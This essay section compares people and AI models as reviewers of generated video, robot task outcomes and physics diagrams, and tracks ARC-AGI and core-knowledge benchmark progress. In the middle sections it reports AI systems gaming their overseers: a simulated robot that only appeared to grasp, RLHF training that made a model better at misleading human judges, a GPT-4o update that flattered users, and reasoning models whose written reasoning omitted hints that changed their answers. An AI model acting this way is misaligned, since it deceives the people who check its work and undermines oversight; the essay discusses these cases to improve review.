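People judge physical plausibility very well when they can compare a generated clip with a real one. For the Physics-IQ benchmark, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, 2026) filmed simple experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, and had eight models generate what happens next. Five doctoral students then saw the real and generated versions side by side and chose the more physically plausible one. The researchers blurred both versions so that sharpness wouldn't give the answer away. The students chose the generated clip in only 3 of 200 trials.

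Motamed and colleagues also showed such pairs to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked which clip was generated. It was right about 78% of the time on average, ranging from 55.6% to 86.9% depending on the generator. It did worst on clips from OpenAI's Sora, which looked the most realistic. The students never preferred a Sora clip to the real one, so realistic looks seem to have misled the model much more than the students. However, the model and the students answered different questions, and both Gemini 1.5 Pro and the generators are now old.

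When the students compared two generated clips, they agreed with the benchmark less often, favouring the clip from the higher-scoring generator in 67 of 100 trials. Physics-IQ bases its score on how closely the location, timing and amount of movement match the real recording, not on whether the clip makes sense.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited this method and found flaws. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the physics being tested, such as the turning of the apparatus. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform when only the brush was rotating. The corrections changed the order of four of the 15 pairs among six newer generators, and the top generator fell to third. These changes don't establish whether the new order is closer to human judgment. But people found the problems by watching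 the videos and reading the prompts, which is easy to skip when there is an average score to rely on.

### The faults that keep coming back

In VideoPhy-2, generators broke rules about the conservation of mass and momentum most often, in about 40% of cases. They broke rules about reflection and buoyancy less than 20% of the time.

Many of the examples are simpler than the school physics that the names suggest. A wooden board appears from nowhere, a frisbee rises before the hand touches it, and a tennis player passes through the net. These clips violate expectations about persistence, contact and solidity that even infants have. Other clips, such as one of a rock that speeds up as it rolls uphill, violate expectations that people learn later. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Gemini proposed most of the rules that people checked, although raters could add their own.

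Reviewers therefore seem to have the right expectations for spotting some of the most common faults. These studies can't show how often people catch faults, because they use people's ratings as the correct answers. Tests with planted violations avoid this problem. For example, *Principia* (2026) includes rendered clips that each break a known physical relation, so the correct answer doesn't depend on raters' opinions.

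Tests with planted faults can skew models' answers. *TRAVL* (2025) found that the wording of an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos, steered models towards the implausible answer even when they saw no video. *TRAVL*'s own benchmark pairs plausible with implausible clips to reduce reliance on such cues. When *PhyDetEx* (2025) told models that the clips came from a video generator, the models identified more of the impossible clips but misjudged more of the possible ones.

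That is mostly what a stricter threshold would produce, though the models' explanations of the faults also became more precise. A person who reviews AI output already knows where it came from and may be just as suspicious, so a fair comparison should give the model the same information.

### Physics diagrams and the missing answer key

The largest published gap between a model judge and people comes from a task where common sense is of limited use. *OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked image generators to complete diagrams from Chinese physics courses, for instance by drawing a second ray of light through a lens to find where an image forms. GPT-5.1 graded each result as 0, 0.5 or 1. Three physics graduate students graded the same task, and the table shows the average scores.

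| Image generator | GPT-5.1 as judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Nano Banana | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Doubao Seedream 4.0 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-Plus | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The judge ranked the generators in nearly the same order as the students did, except that it swapped the top two. But it scored every generator 0.41 to 0.48 higher than the students did. A team could use such a judge to choose between two generators, but not to decide whether a particular diagram is fit for a textbook.

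Common sense may not explain why the students did better, because they had two other advantages. They had studied physics, and people can't work out where a lens focuses light from their early expectations about objects. They also had the correct diagram on the screen next to the generated one, which made stray lines much easier to notice. The judge's prompt included the problem and the generated image, but no correct diagram.

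Results on the benchmark's written answers suggest that the answer key matters a great deal. The model judges did have the standard solution for these, and they gave average scores only 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points higher than experts did. The key may not account for the whole difference, because grading text is also easier for a language model than grading a drawing.

*WMEval* (2026) suggests that a model judge becomes more lenient than people as generated images get worse. People and the judge used the same rubric to rate how well scenes matched their descriptions. They gave similar scores to a reference scene made with ordinary graphics software (0.92 from the judge, 0.90 from people). On the two weakest generators, the judge gave 0.73 and 0.78, while people gave 0.51 and 0.52. The rubric doesn't cover physics.

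Training and the answer key therefore probably explain most of the OmniPhys gap, and sharper perception probably explains some of it. Researchers could test this by giving the judge the correct diagrams and having people without physics training grade the same images. I expect untrained people to be lenient too, since a wrong ray diagram can look sensible.

### Did the robot finish the task?

Robotics researchers increasingly rely on models to decide which of thousands of recorded attempts succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

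The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. No model scored above 60% on assembly tasks that require fitting parts together. Whether a peg is fully in its hole may show in only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the crucial area raised Gemini's score by just 2.3 points overall, so difficulty seeing small details explains only part of the poor performance.

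Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the outputs of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. These often mentioned the doubtful point but still reported success. One included the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, but no answer. In another case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the output described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

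This leniency isn't universal. *OSCAR* (2026) had a model judge 100 real robot videos, with instructions to count a task as done only if it was fully complete. The model rejected 45 of the 50 failures but also 17 of the 50 successes. So the prompt and the choice of model may determine whether a model errs more by accepting failures or by rejecting successes.

Training a model specially for the job helps mainly with familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of one robot model. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, the trained system's AUC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model it was built from. The five specialised detectors in FailBench also did worse than their base models. One of them had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but on FailBench's balanced test it called 58 of 60 attempts failures. About 80% of the attempts in its original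 test were failures, so labelling nearly everything a failure was enough to score well there.

The best recent result is much closer to human performance. In *PROVE* (2026), one person labelled simulated robot attempts from the instruction, the starting scene and several final views, with a replay for doubtful cases. A second person agreed with those labels on 95.4% of 1,000 attempts. The automatic evaluator matched the reference labels on 96.8% of the full benchmark. In a separate audit, people reviewed 8,677 attempts on which the evaluator and the simulator's success check gave different verdicts. The reviewers saw neither verdict, and their judgments matched the evaluator's 95.4% of the time.

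Agreement gives a rough idea of how accurate individual people are. If two people are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

share of cases where they agree = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 95.4% between two people implies that each person is right about 98% of the time. For recordings of AI agents operating phones, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 88.4% agreement between people, which implies about 94% accuracy. Both accuracy estimates are too high if people tend to make the same mistakes.

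*WAtcher* (2026) labelled hazards in robot recordings from a log of contact forces, while two people labelled 300 stretches from the video alone. The people agreed with the log-based labels 95.7% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over grazing contacts with very little force. GPT-6 Astra received both the video and the log for 100 of the most ambiguous stretches, and it agreed with two people on 88% of them. People expect objects to affect each other by touching, but they can't judge from that how hard a touch was, which a force sensor measures.

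### The hand that only seemed to grasp

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips came closer to the goal. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

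Even careful reviewers can mistakenly believe that a hand is holding an object. When a hand covers an object and seems to close around it, people expect contact. In daily life they are nearly always right, and they can usually judge depth by using both eyes and moving their heads. A single fixed camera takes away those depth cues, so reviewers infer contact that the image doesn't show. A second reviewer watching the same view would probably make the same mistake, so measuring agreement between reviewers wouldn't reveal it.

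More cameras are the obvious remedy, and many robotics datasets now have them, but they only help a checker that compares the views. In one FailBench example, a gripper seems to hold some grapes in the first camera's view, while the other two views show the grapes still on the table. Gemma 4 had all three views and accepted the attempt. A person who looked at all three would very likely reject it, but a hurried person who looked only at the first could make the same mistake as in 2017. A team can guard against this by first showing the view that would best reveal a failure.

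### When intuitive physics is wrong

A ball that rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green reported that over half of the undergraduates who drew the paths of objects in problems like this showed serious misconceptions, and many drew a path that continued to curve. Some of them had taken physics courses.

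A reviewer with that belief might reject a correct diagram or accept a written explanation that gets the motion wrong. Animations seem safer. When Mary Kaiser, Dennis Proffitt and others showed people animations of the curved-tube problem, many who had chosen a curved path on paper recognised the straight one as natural. This fits the earlier distinction between noticing that something is wrong and predicting what will happen. Where possible, a team should let reviewers watch a simulation of the motion instead of checking a drawing or description.

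Animation won't help reviewers judge events too complicated for people to have clear expectations about, or optical and magnetic effects that people don't see every day. For those, reviewers need training, a reference answer or a calculation.

### Reading motives into software

People also apply expectations about agents to software. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that mostly turned their own sentences into questions. Professionals do this too. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful robot attempts, and the criteria for a high grade included picking up the object "confidently, without hesitation". Smooth movement can be worth rewarding, but a robot's pause isn't evidence of doubt. The same criteria mention robots that stop because they are still computing the next movement,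 so a faster computer could make the same robot look more confident.

The expectation that agents have reasons for what they do becomes a bigger problem when a model supplies the reasons, because reviewers tend to assume that a sensible explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%. Newer models may do better, but reviewers should still look at what an agent did before they read why it did it. The annotators of the phone recordings saw the agent's reasoning alongside its screenshots and actions, which could have influenced their verdicts.

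### Answers trained to win approval

The robot hand succeeded because training rewarded whatever people approved of. The same can happen with text. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long passage or programs it had written. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programs.

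This result now looks weaker. In 2025, other researchers who had reviewed the code argued on the forum LessWrong that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. So the size of the increase shouldn't be taken as typical of training on human feedback.

The risk is real, however. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which in effect made users overseers who rewarded what felt right at the time.

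Common sense gives little protection when a model is trained on human approval, because the training selects for errors that people don't notice. If reviewers reliably reject videos in which objects vanish but miss wrong shadows, a generator trained on their verdicts will learn to stop making objects vanish but will still get shadows wrong. The people whose approval trains a model shouldn't be the only ones who test it, and the tests should check for faults that those people are known to miss.

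### Tired reviewers and bad advice

A person who can spot a vanishing mug in a ten-second test may miss it in the third hour of a shift. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump, and they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Reviewing AI output is often similar, with long stretches in which nothing is wrong.

The two engineers who graded robot attempts spread their work over 15 days and graded at most 160 cases per session to limit fatigue. At that pace, one person would need 55 sessions to review the 8,677 attempts in the PROVE audit. A team could measure how fatigue affects accuracy by planting known errors at different points in a shift and comparing the share caught at each point.

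Advice from an AI system can reduce reviewers' accuracy more than tiredness does. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group graded 20% correctly and the middle group 25%, and even the most experienced group graded only 45% correctly.

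This is one way a person and an AI system together can do worse than the better of the two alone, as they did on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A mammogram leaves much more room for doubt than a disappearing mug, so people may be harder to talk out of a common sense objection. The danger would be greatest for brief or partly hidden events, when a reviewer isn't sure what they saw and the AI checker finds no problem.

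Before showing reviewers an AI checker's findings, a team can record each reviewer's own verdict. It can then measure how often the findings change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

### How much of the video does the reviewer see?

Reviewers with good judgment can still miss an error if a system shows them only a selection of frames, because the frames that reveal it may be missing. In the IntPhys-X tests by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, people's accuracy on the timing of synthetic clips fell from 95.0% at 30 frames per second to 72.1% at 2, which eliminated about half of their lead over guessing. At the lower rate, frames are half a second apart, so a drumstick can strike the drum and rise again without any frame showing the contact.

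Automatic judges often work under the same limit or a tighter one. The plausibility judge in *WBench* (2026) receives two frames per second. FailBench gave 32 stills to models that couldn't take video, and RoboJev uses ten frames per attempt, plus final frames from other cameras if there are any. For evenly spaced frames, the chance that at least one of them catches a brief event is

chance of catching it = length of the event ÷ time between frames

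as long as the event is shorter than the gap. The table applies this to an invented case, a 30-second video in which a gripper passes through a cup for a quarter of a second.

| What the checker receives | Time between frames | Chance that a frame shows the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30 frames per second | 0.03 seconds | 100% |
| 2 frames per second | 0.5 seconds | 50% |
| 32 frames in all | 0.94 seconds | 27% |
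| 10 frames in all | 3 seconds | 8% |

If the cup vanishes for good, though, even ten frames will probably show that it is gone. Low frame rates therefore hide passing contacts, brief overlaps and bad timing much more than they hide lasting faults, such as missing objects.

Some of the human lead in reviewing could come from watching the whole video while the model sees only a sample of frames. A team should therefore test its AI checker at a higher frame rate before paying people to catch what it misses. People would lose any such advantage if a reviewing tool showed them only a row of thumbnails to save time. Someone who sees only the start and end of a robot's attempt can tell that the cup reached the shelf, but not that it passed through the shelf above on the way.

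## How fast is the gap closing, and what might keep part of it open?

A human lead that comes from seeing more frames could end as soon as a team pays for a higher frame rate, but other leads may last longer. The best-documented gap to have closed is on ARC-AGI, a puzzle series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only core knowledge, such as expectations about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. Within 18 months, models went from failing nearly every puzzle in the second version to solving nearly all of them. But the puzzles leave out much of what an overseer has to see, so they are a poor guide to how long people will be better at spotting a vanishing mug.

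### From 3% to 95.8% in 18 months

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that loose blocks fall until they land on something, and red ones vanish when they land. Anyone can follow such a rule without schooling, but solvers can't memorise it in advance because each puzzle has its own.

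*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that o3, then OpenAI's reasoning model, solved 3% of the puzzles. The later scores come from ARC Prize (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

| Date | Model | Solved | Failed | Time to halve the failure rate, at the pace since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | 97% | |
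| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 62.4% | 11 months |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 5.0% | 2.5 months |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 4.2% | 8 months |

Over the whole period, the failure rate halved about every four months:

halving time = 18 months ÷ log₂(97 ÷ 4.2) ≈ 4 months

Winning scores in the yearly ARC Prize competition, whose entries must run offline on limited hardware, improved at almost the same pace. The top score on its private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. At that rate, the error rate halved in just under four months. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model, four modest graphics cards and twelve hours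 of computing. By December, then, a small team could achieve what had required a frontier model in the summer.

At least two testers without training solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but ARC Prize put the average tester's score at about 60% when it launched the benchmark. Models had passed that average by the summer of 2026.

### Why the trend makes a poor forecast

If the failure rate halved every four months, it would fall to 1% by the summer of 2027. That projection is uncertain because the pace varied about fourfold between the periods in the table. The latest scores also depend on very few puzzles. The hidden test set has 120, so the gain from 95.0% to 95.8% is about one puzzle. Some of the remaining failures may be on puzzles with more than one defensible answer.

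A single failure rate can also hide a slow component. Suppose that most failures are of a kind that halves every three months, but a few are of a kind that halves only once a year:

failure rate after t months = 92% × 2^(−t/3) + 5% × 2^(−t/12)

After 18 months, the total failure rate is 3.2%. Someone who knew only the first and last figures would estimate a halving time of 3.7 months and expect a rate of 0.3% a year later. The true rate would be 1.0%, and about nine in ten of the remaining failures would be of the kind that declines slowly. Those may be the errors a team still wants people to catch.

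The pace differs even more between benchmarks. On BabyVision, the failure rate halved in under three months, though models gained a Python tool along the way. On IntPhys 2, halving took roughly 16 months, if the unconfirmed 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra is right. If that slower pace held, models would match people on IntPhys 2's held-out clips in late 2028. That date deserves little trust because it rests on two scores, one of them unconfirmed, but it still shows how misleading it would be to apply ARC-AGI's pace to video.

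Developers' effort probably explains some of the difference. The four largest American AI developers all reported ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025, and that year's winning entry relied heavily on artificial practice puzzles. Few developers put comparable work into getting models to notice physically impossible events, such as a cup passing through a shelf.

### A new test, and two ways to take it

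ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

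That baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for puzzle skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it for each level as the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The median excludes people who gave up, and about half of those who finished needed more actions, so a typical person would score below 100% even though at least one person has solved each game.

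Models have taken the test in two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the developer's own software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best at launch | 0.51% | not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not given |
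| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By early December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| By early December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The latest scores come from Faisal. Mowshowitz had given Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in November.

This history shows that a forecast can also badly underestimate progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. At the pace from March to July, the failure rate would have taken about three years to halve, but it then more than halved in two months.

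Much of the gap between people and models on this test was due to memory. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, but at least 96.7% in the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning switched off. In July, OpenAI had already found that keeping past reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

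Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any model. Their software has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard setup. The researchers reran low-scoring games and kept the better score, but that could hardly account for a gain of 82 percentage points.

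ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare developers on equal terms, and thinks a truly general system should succeed in it. The adapted setup is more informative for oversight, because a team can use whatever software works best with its AI checker, and because people also keep their memories between moves. With the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

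Mixing the two setups exaggerates progress, though. In its announcement, OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's own software. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

### What a grid leaves out

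In ARC-AGI-3, a model receives each scene as a 64-by-64 grid of numbers, one for each coloured square. People see the grid as a picture, which suits them, but the model gets a perfect description of the scene, which no camera could supply. It therefore never has to tell a rope from its shadow or decide whether a gripper is touching a cup.

The games also follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Astra's notes on them look like algebra, recording where each object is, which control moves it and what has to happen in what order. When it could run code, Astra built a small library of programs for one maze game, including one that predicted where the guards would go. This is an impressive use of core knowledge, but it works because the rules are simple enough to write down. ARC Prize itself points out that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus (2026), a long-standing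 critic of language models, is generally favourable in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but he calls the robustness of this ability the key question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

The October results of Guo and colleagues support that caution, since GPT-6 Astra scored about 40 points below people on questions about real scenes. The same model scored at the ceiling on one test of common sense and barely half on another. The most obvious of several differences between the tests is that the second requires interpreting a real image.

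ARC-AGI also helps test whether engineers have to build core knowledge into a machine. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that has no neural network and relies on search, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Built-in priors can therefore solve a surprising share of the puzzles for very little money, but the models that solve over 90% are general learners.

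### Does scale close the gap?

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found little sign that larger models reliably have better common sense. If they did, a team could expect the human lead to shrink as developers built them. The paper's benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 concepts from developmental psychology. Li, Gao and colleagues tested 230 models with 11 prompts. The table compares people with OpenAI's o1, the model with the best average.

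| Concept | People | o1 | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what others see | 92.0% | 55.2% | 37 points |
| Hidden objects still exist | 88.1% | 57.0% | 31 points |
| How things interact physically | 91.5% | 75.5% | 16 points |
| Objects stay whole over time | 78.9% | 64.0% | 15 points |
| Looks can change while properties don't | 90.7% | 87.8% | 3 points |
| How mechanisms work | 87.7% | 85.1% | 3 points |
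| What others want | 82.0% | 87.5% | −6 points |
| Using tools | 91.9% | 98.2% | −6 points |

Li and colleagues fitted a line of accuracy against model size for each concept. Accuracy rose significantly less with size on seven of the nine concepts they classed as low-level than on the high-level ones. Larger models did worse than smaller ones at judging what other people can see. Models trained to reason at length did no better overall than their ordinary counterparts.

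The division into low and high levels is somewhat doubtful. It follows Jean Piaget's stages of child development, which put understanding what others want near the end. But infants expect agents to pursue goals from about three months, so on Spelke's account this understanding is among the earliest abilities, and o1 beat people at it. The results are better evidence of a weakness with hidden objects and other viewpoints than of a general failure on whatever infants learn first. Some smaller open models did better than o1 even in these weak areas, scoring 74% on hidden objects and 83% on seeing what others see.

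### Concept Hacking

A model could still get a CoreCognition question right by using a shortcut. To check for this, Li and colleagues took 45 of the questions and altered each picture so that the same question had the opposite answer, a method they call Concept Hacking. In one original picture, a bridge of constant width seems to narrow as it stretches away. A model that has learned to answer "the width is constant" whenever it sees such a bridge will get the original right but fail on the altered picture, where the bridge really does narrow.

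| Original picture | Altered picture | How Li and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | No core knowledge |

Most models did better than chance on both sets but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but fell below chance on the altered pictures. Others showed the reverse pattern, which Li and colleagues attribute to being right for the wrong reason. A model that wrongly labels the first bridge as narrowing will give the same answer for the second, which does narrow.

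The test is good evidence that some models relied on shortcuts. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that larger models rely on them more, because the paper also reports no simple relation between model size and vulnerability to the altered pictures. With only 45 pairs, a model's scores on the two sets could also differ by 15 points by chance. An altered picture may also be stranger than the original, and therefore harder even for a model that understood the concept.

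### Bigger is not the same as better

More recent results seem to show more progress. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 235 questions that seem easy for people, such as counting the objects in a picture or writing a string of an exact length. It tested 38 models and reported in July 2026 that those with higher scores on a general index of ability also did better on these questions. The table shows how far two model families improved.

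| Model | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |

This finding seems to conflict with CoreCognition's because the two studies define scale differently. Li and colleagues compared models by their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, while Santelmo and colleagues compared them by general ability, which also reflects better training data and methods. When Santelmo and colleagues looked at size within one model family, they too found inconsistent gains. On several kinds of reasoning, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters scored 10 to 14 points lower than one with 35 billion.

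The ARC-AGI results fit the same explanation. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026, close to the 37.6% that the best commercial model scored a year earlier. Model size therefore can't have been the most important factor.

The content of the questions also explains some of the disagreement. Nearly half of Blind-Spots-Bench is text, and much of that text concerns logic or spelling, which have little to do with how objects behave. The two benchmarks overlap in perception, where the newer models remained weak, and none got more than 57% of the counting questions right. So newer models probably do improve on core knowledge, though more slowly on pictures than on text, while making the same kind of model larger doesn't reliably help. Running the models of late 2026 on CoreCognition would be a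 simple test. If they still lag as far as o1 did on questions about hidden objects and other viewpoints, that would strongly support the pessimistic reading.

### Why new benchmarks start with a large gap

Researchers often build benchmarks from questions that current models get wrong, so both the size of the gap at launch and the speed at which it closes can be misleading. For Blind-Spots-Bench, students in a graduate course on AI each had to submit five questions that looked easy for people but that frontier chatbots had failed in October 2025. The researchers then dropped any that models solved easily or that were too hard for people. They didn't test people on the final set, so the benchmark doesn't measure how large the human lead is.

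An invented case shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of 1,000 everyday tasks right, and their mistakes are unrelated. A researcher keeps the tasks that the person got right and the model got wrong:

tasks kept = 1,000 × 90% × 10% = 90

On those 90 tasks, the person scores 100% and the model 0%, so the benchmark would seem to prove a deep human advantage even though the two are equally good.

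The gap would then start to close even if models did not improve. Suppose half of the model's failures were bad luck on tasks that it gets right half the time. The same model would score 25% if tested again. A new model that was no better overall, but made unrelated mistakes, would score 90%, and its developer could announce a rise from 0% to 90% without any progress.

Real benchmarks are less extreme, since models tend to share mistakes and most researchers don't filter this strictly. But the effect is visible in the questions students collected because the chatbots of October 2025 failed them. GPT-5, released two months earlier, later got 70.6% of the text questions right on average. It solved 82.4% of them in at least one of four attempts, so its success on some questions depended on luck. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 may also overstate progress, because the students aimed their questions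 at the older generation's weaknesses.

Tests that come from child psychology are less exposed to this. The children's tasks in LEVANTE-bench existed before anyone thought of giving them to language models, and the scenes in InfLevel come from infant research. Results on these tests are therefore better evidence of a real human lead, or of progress when the gap closes. ARC-AGI is partly exposed. The foundation calibrates its games with human testers, but it openly aims each new version at what current AI still can't do. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. Models will probably score low at first, but overseers will learn very little from those scores about how well models understand objects and agents.

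The gaps are real despite the selection effect. If people can still easily find simple tasks that every model fails, some of those tasks will come up in real work. A team needs to know how common they are, and could find out by counting the errors that only people catch in a random sample of its own AI outputs. Benchmark builders could help by publishing how many candidate questions they tried for each one they kept. A rise in that number from year to year would be fairly good evidence that the human lead was shrinking.

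### Will more frames be enough?

The low frame rate is the easiest cause to remove. A higher rate should help with brief contacts and missed beats if the model can use the extra frames. It probably won't help with faults such as a wrong material, which a few frames are enough to show.

Going from 2 to 30 frames per second means processing 15 times as many images, but a team can limit the extra compute by using the higher rate only where something moves quickly. Any human lead that depends on frame rate alone is therefore unlikely to last.

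### Do models need to handle things?

Psychologists have long suspected that children learn physics partly by pushing, dropping and stacking things. Models mostly learn from text and pictures that people have made. If handling things is essential, more text and pictures won't close the gap.

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (February 2026). They trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pictures of small block towers. In the interactive version, the model chose how far to move a block and earned a reward based on where the block ended up and whether the tower would stand. In the other version, it learned from examples of the best move. If interaction gives a model real physical intuition, the interactive version should cope better with new tasks.

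Both training methods made models nearly perfect at most of the tasks they had practised, but the models didn't reliably transfer what they had learned to other tasks. Models that had learned to centre a block on top of a tower scored almost nothing for centring one that lay on the floor beside it, though only the distance was different. Models trained by either method to judge stability were right about 60% of the time on photographs of real wooden towers, below the human average.

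The experiment is only a weak test of interaction. The model made one move at a time and never saw the tower it had built. In a follow-up, it saw pictures of two earlier moves and their results before choosing its own, but what it learned didn't carry over to the single-picture task either. The models were small, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. This training was very different from a child's years of play. The result rules out an easy fix, but it doesn't settle whether models need to handle objects.

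The model may instead have failed to use information it already contained. Even before the training began, simple classifiers could tell from its internal activity whether a tower was stable, although they may have relied on a shortcut in the pictures, since a few pixels were enough to reveal the answer. Li and colleagues found a hint of the same problem on CoreCognition, where accuracy rose by over 6% when the prompt explained the concept being tested. Such a weakness could disappear quickly once someone finds the right training or software, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

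ARC-AGI-3 also shows that models can learn from interaction when the world is simple enough. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed, without any change to its parameters. A block tower is different because its rules involve weight, friction and contact, which a still picture shows only indirectly.

### Is watching enough?

The last possible reason part of the gap might stay open is that no amount of video can teach a model all of intuitive physics. The model that Su and colleagues trained on footage from children's head cameras scored at chance on IntPhys 2 in December 2025, and changing the amount or type of footage made little difference in their comparisons.

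| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, trained by Su and colleagues | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera footage | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2-H | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

The last of these models was trained on over 13,000 times as much footage as the one above it and did no better. If more video of the same kind were enough, that increase should have brought some improvement. Su and colleagues suspect that the models are missing the link between what children do and what they then see. They suggest training on recordings that include movement data, such as a newer set of head-camera videos with motion-sensor readings.

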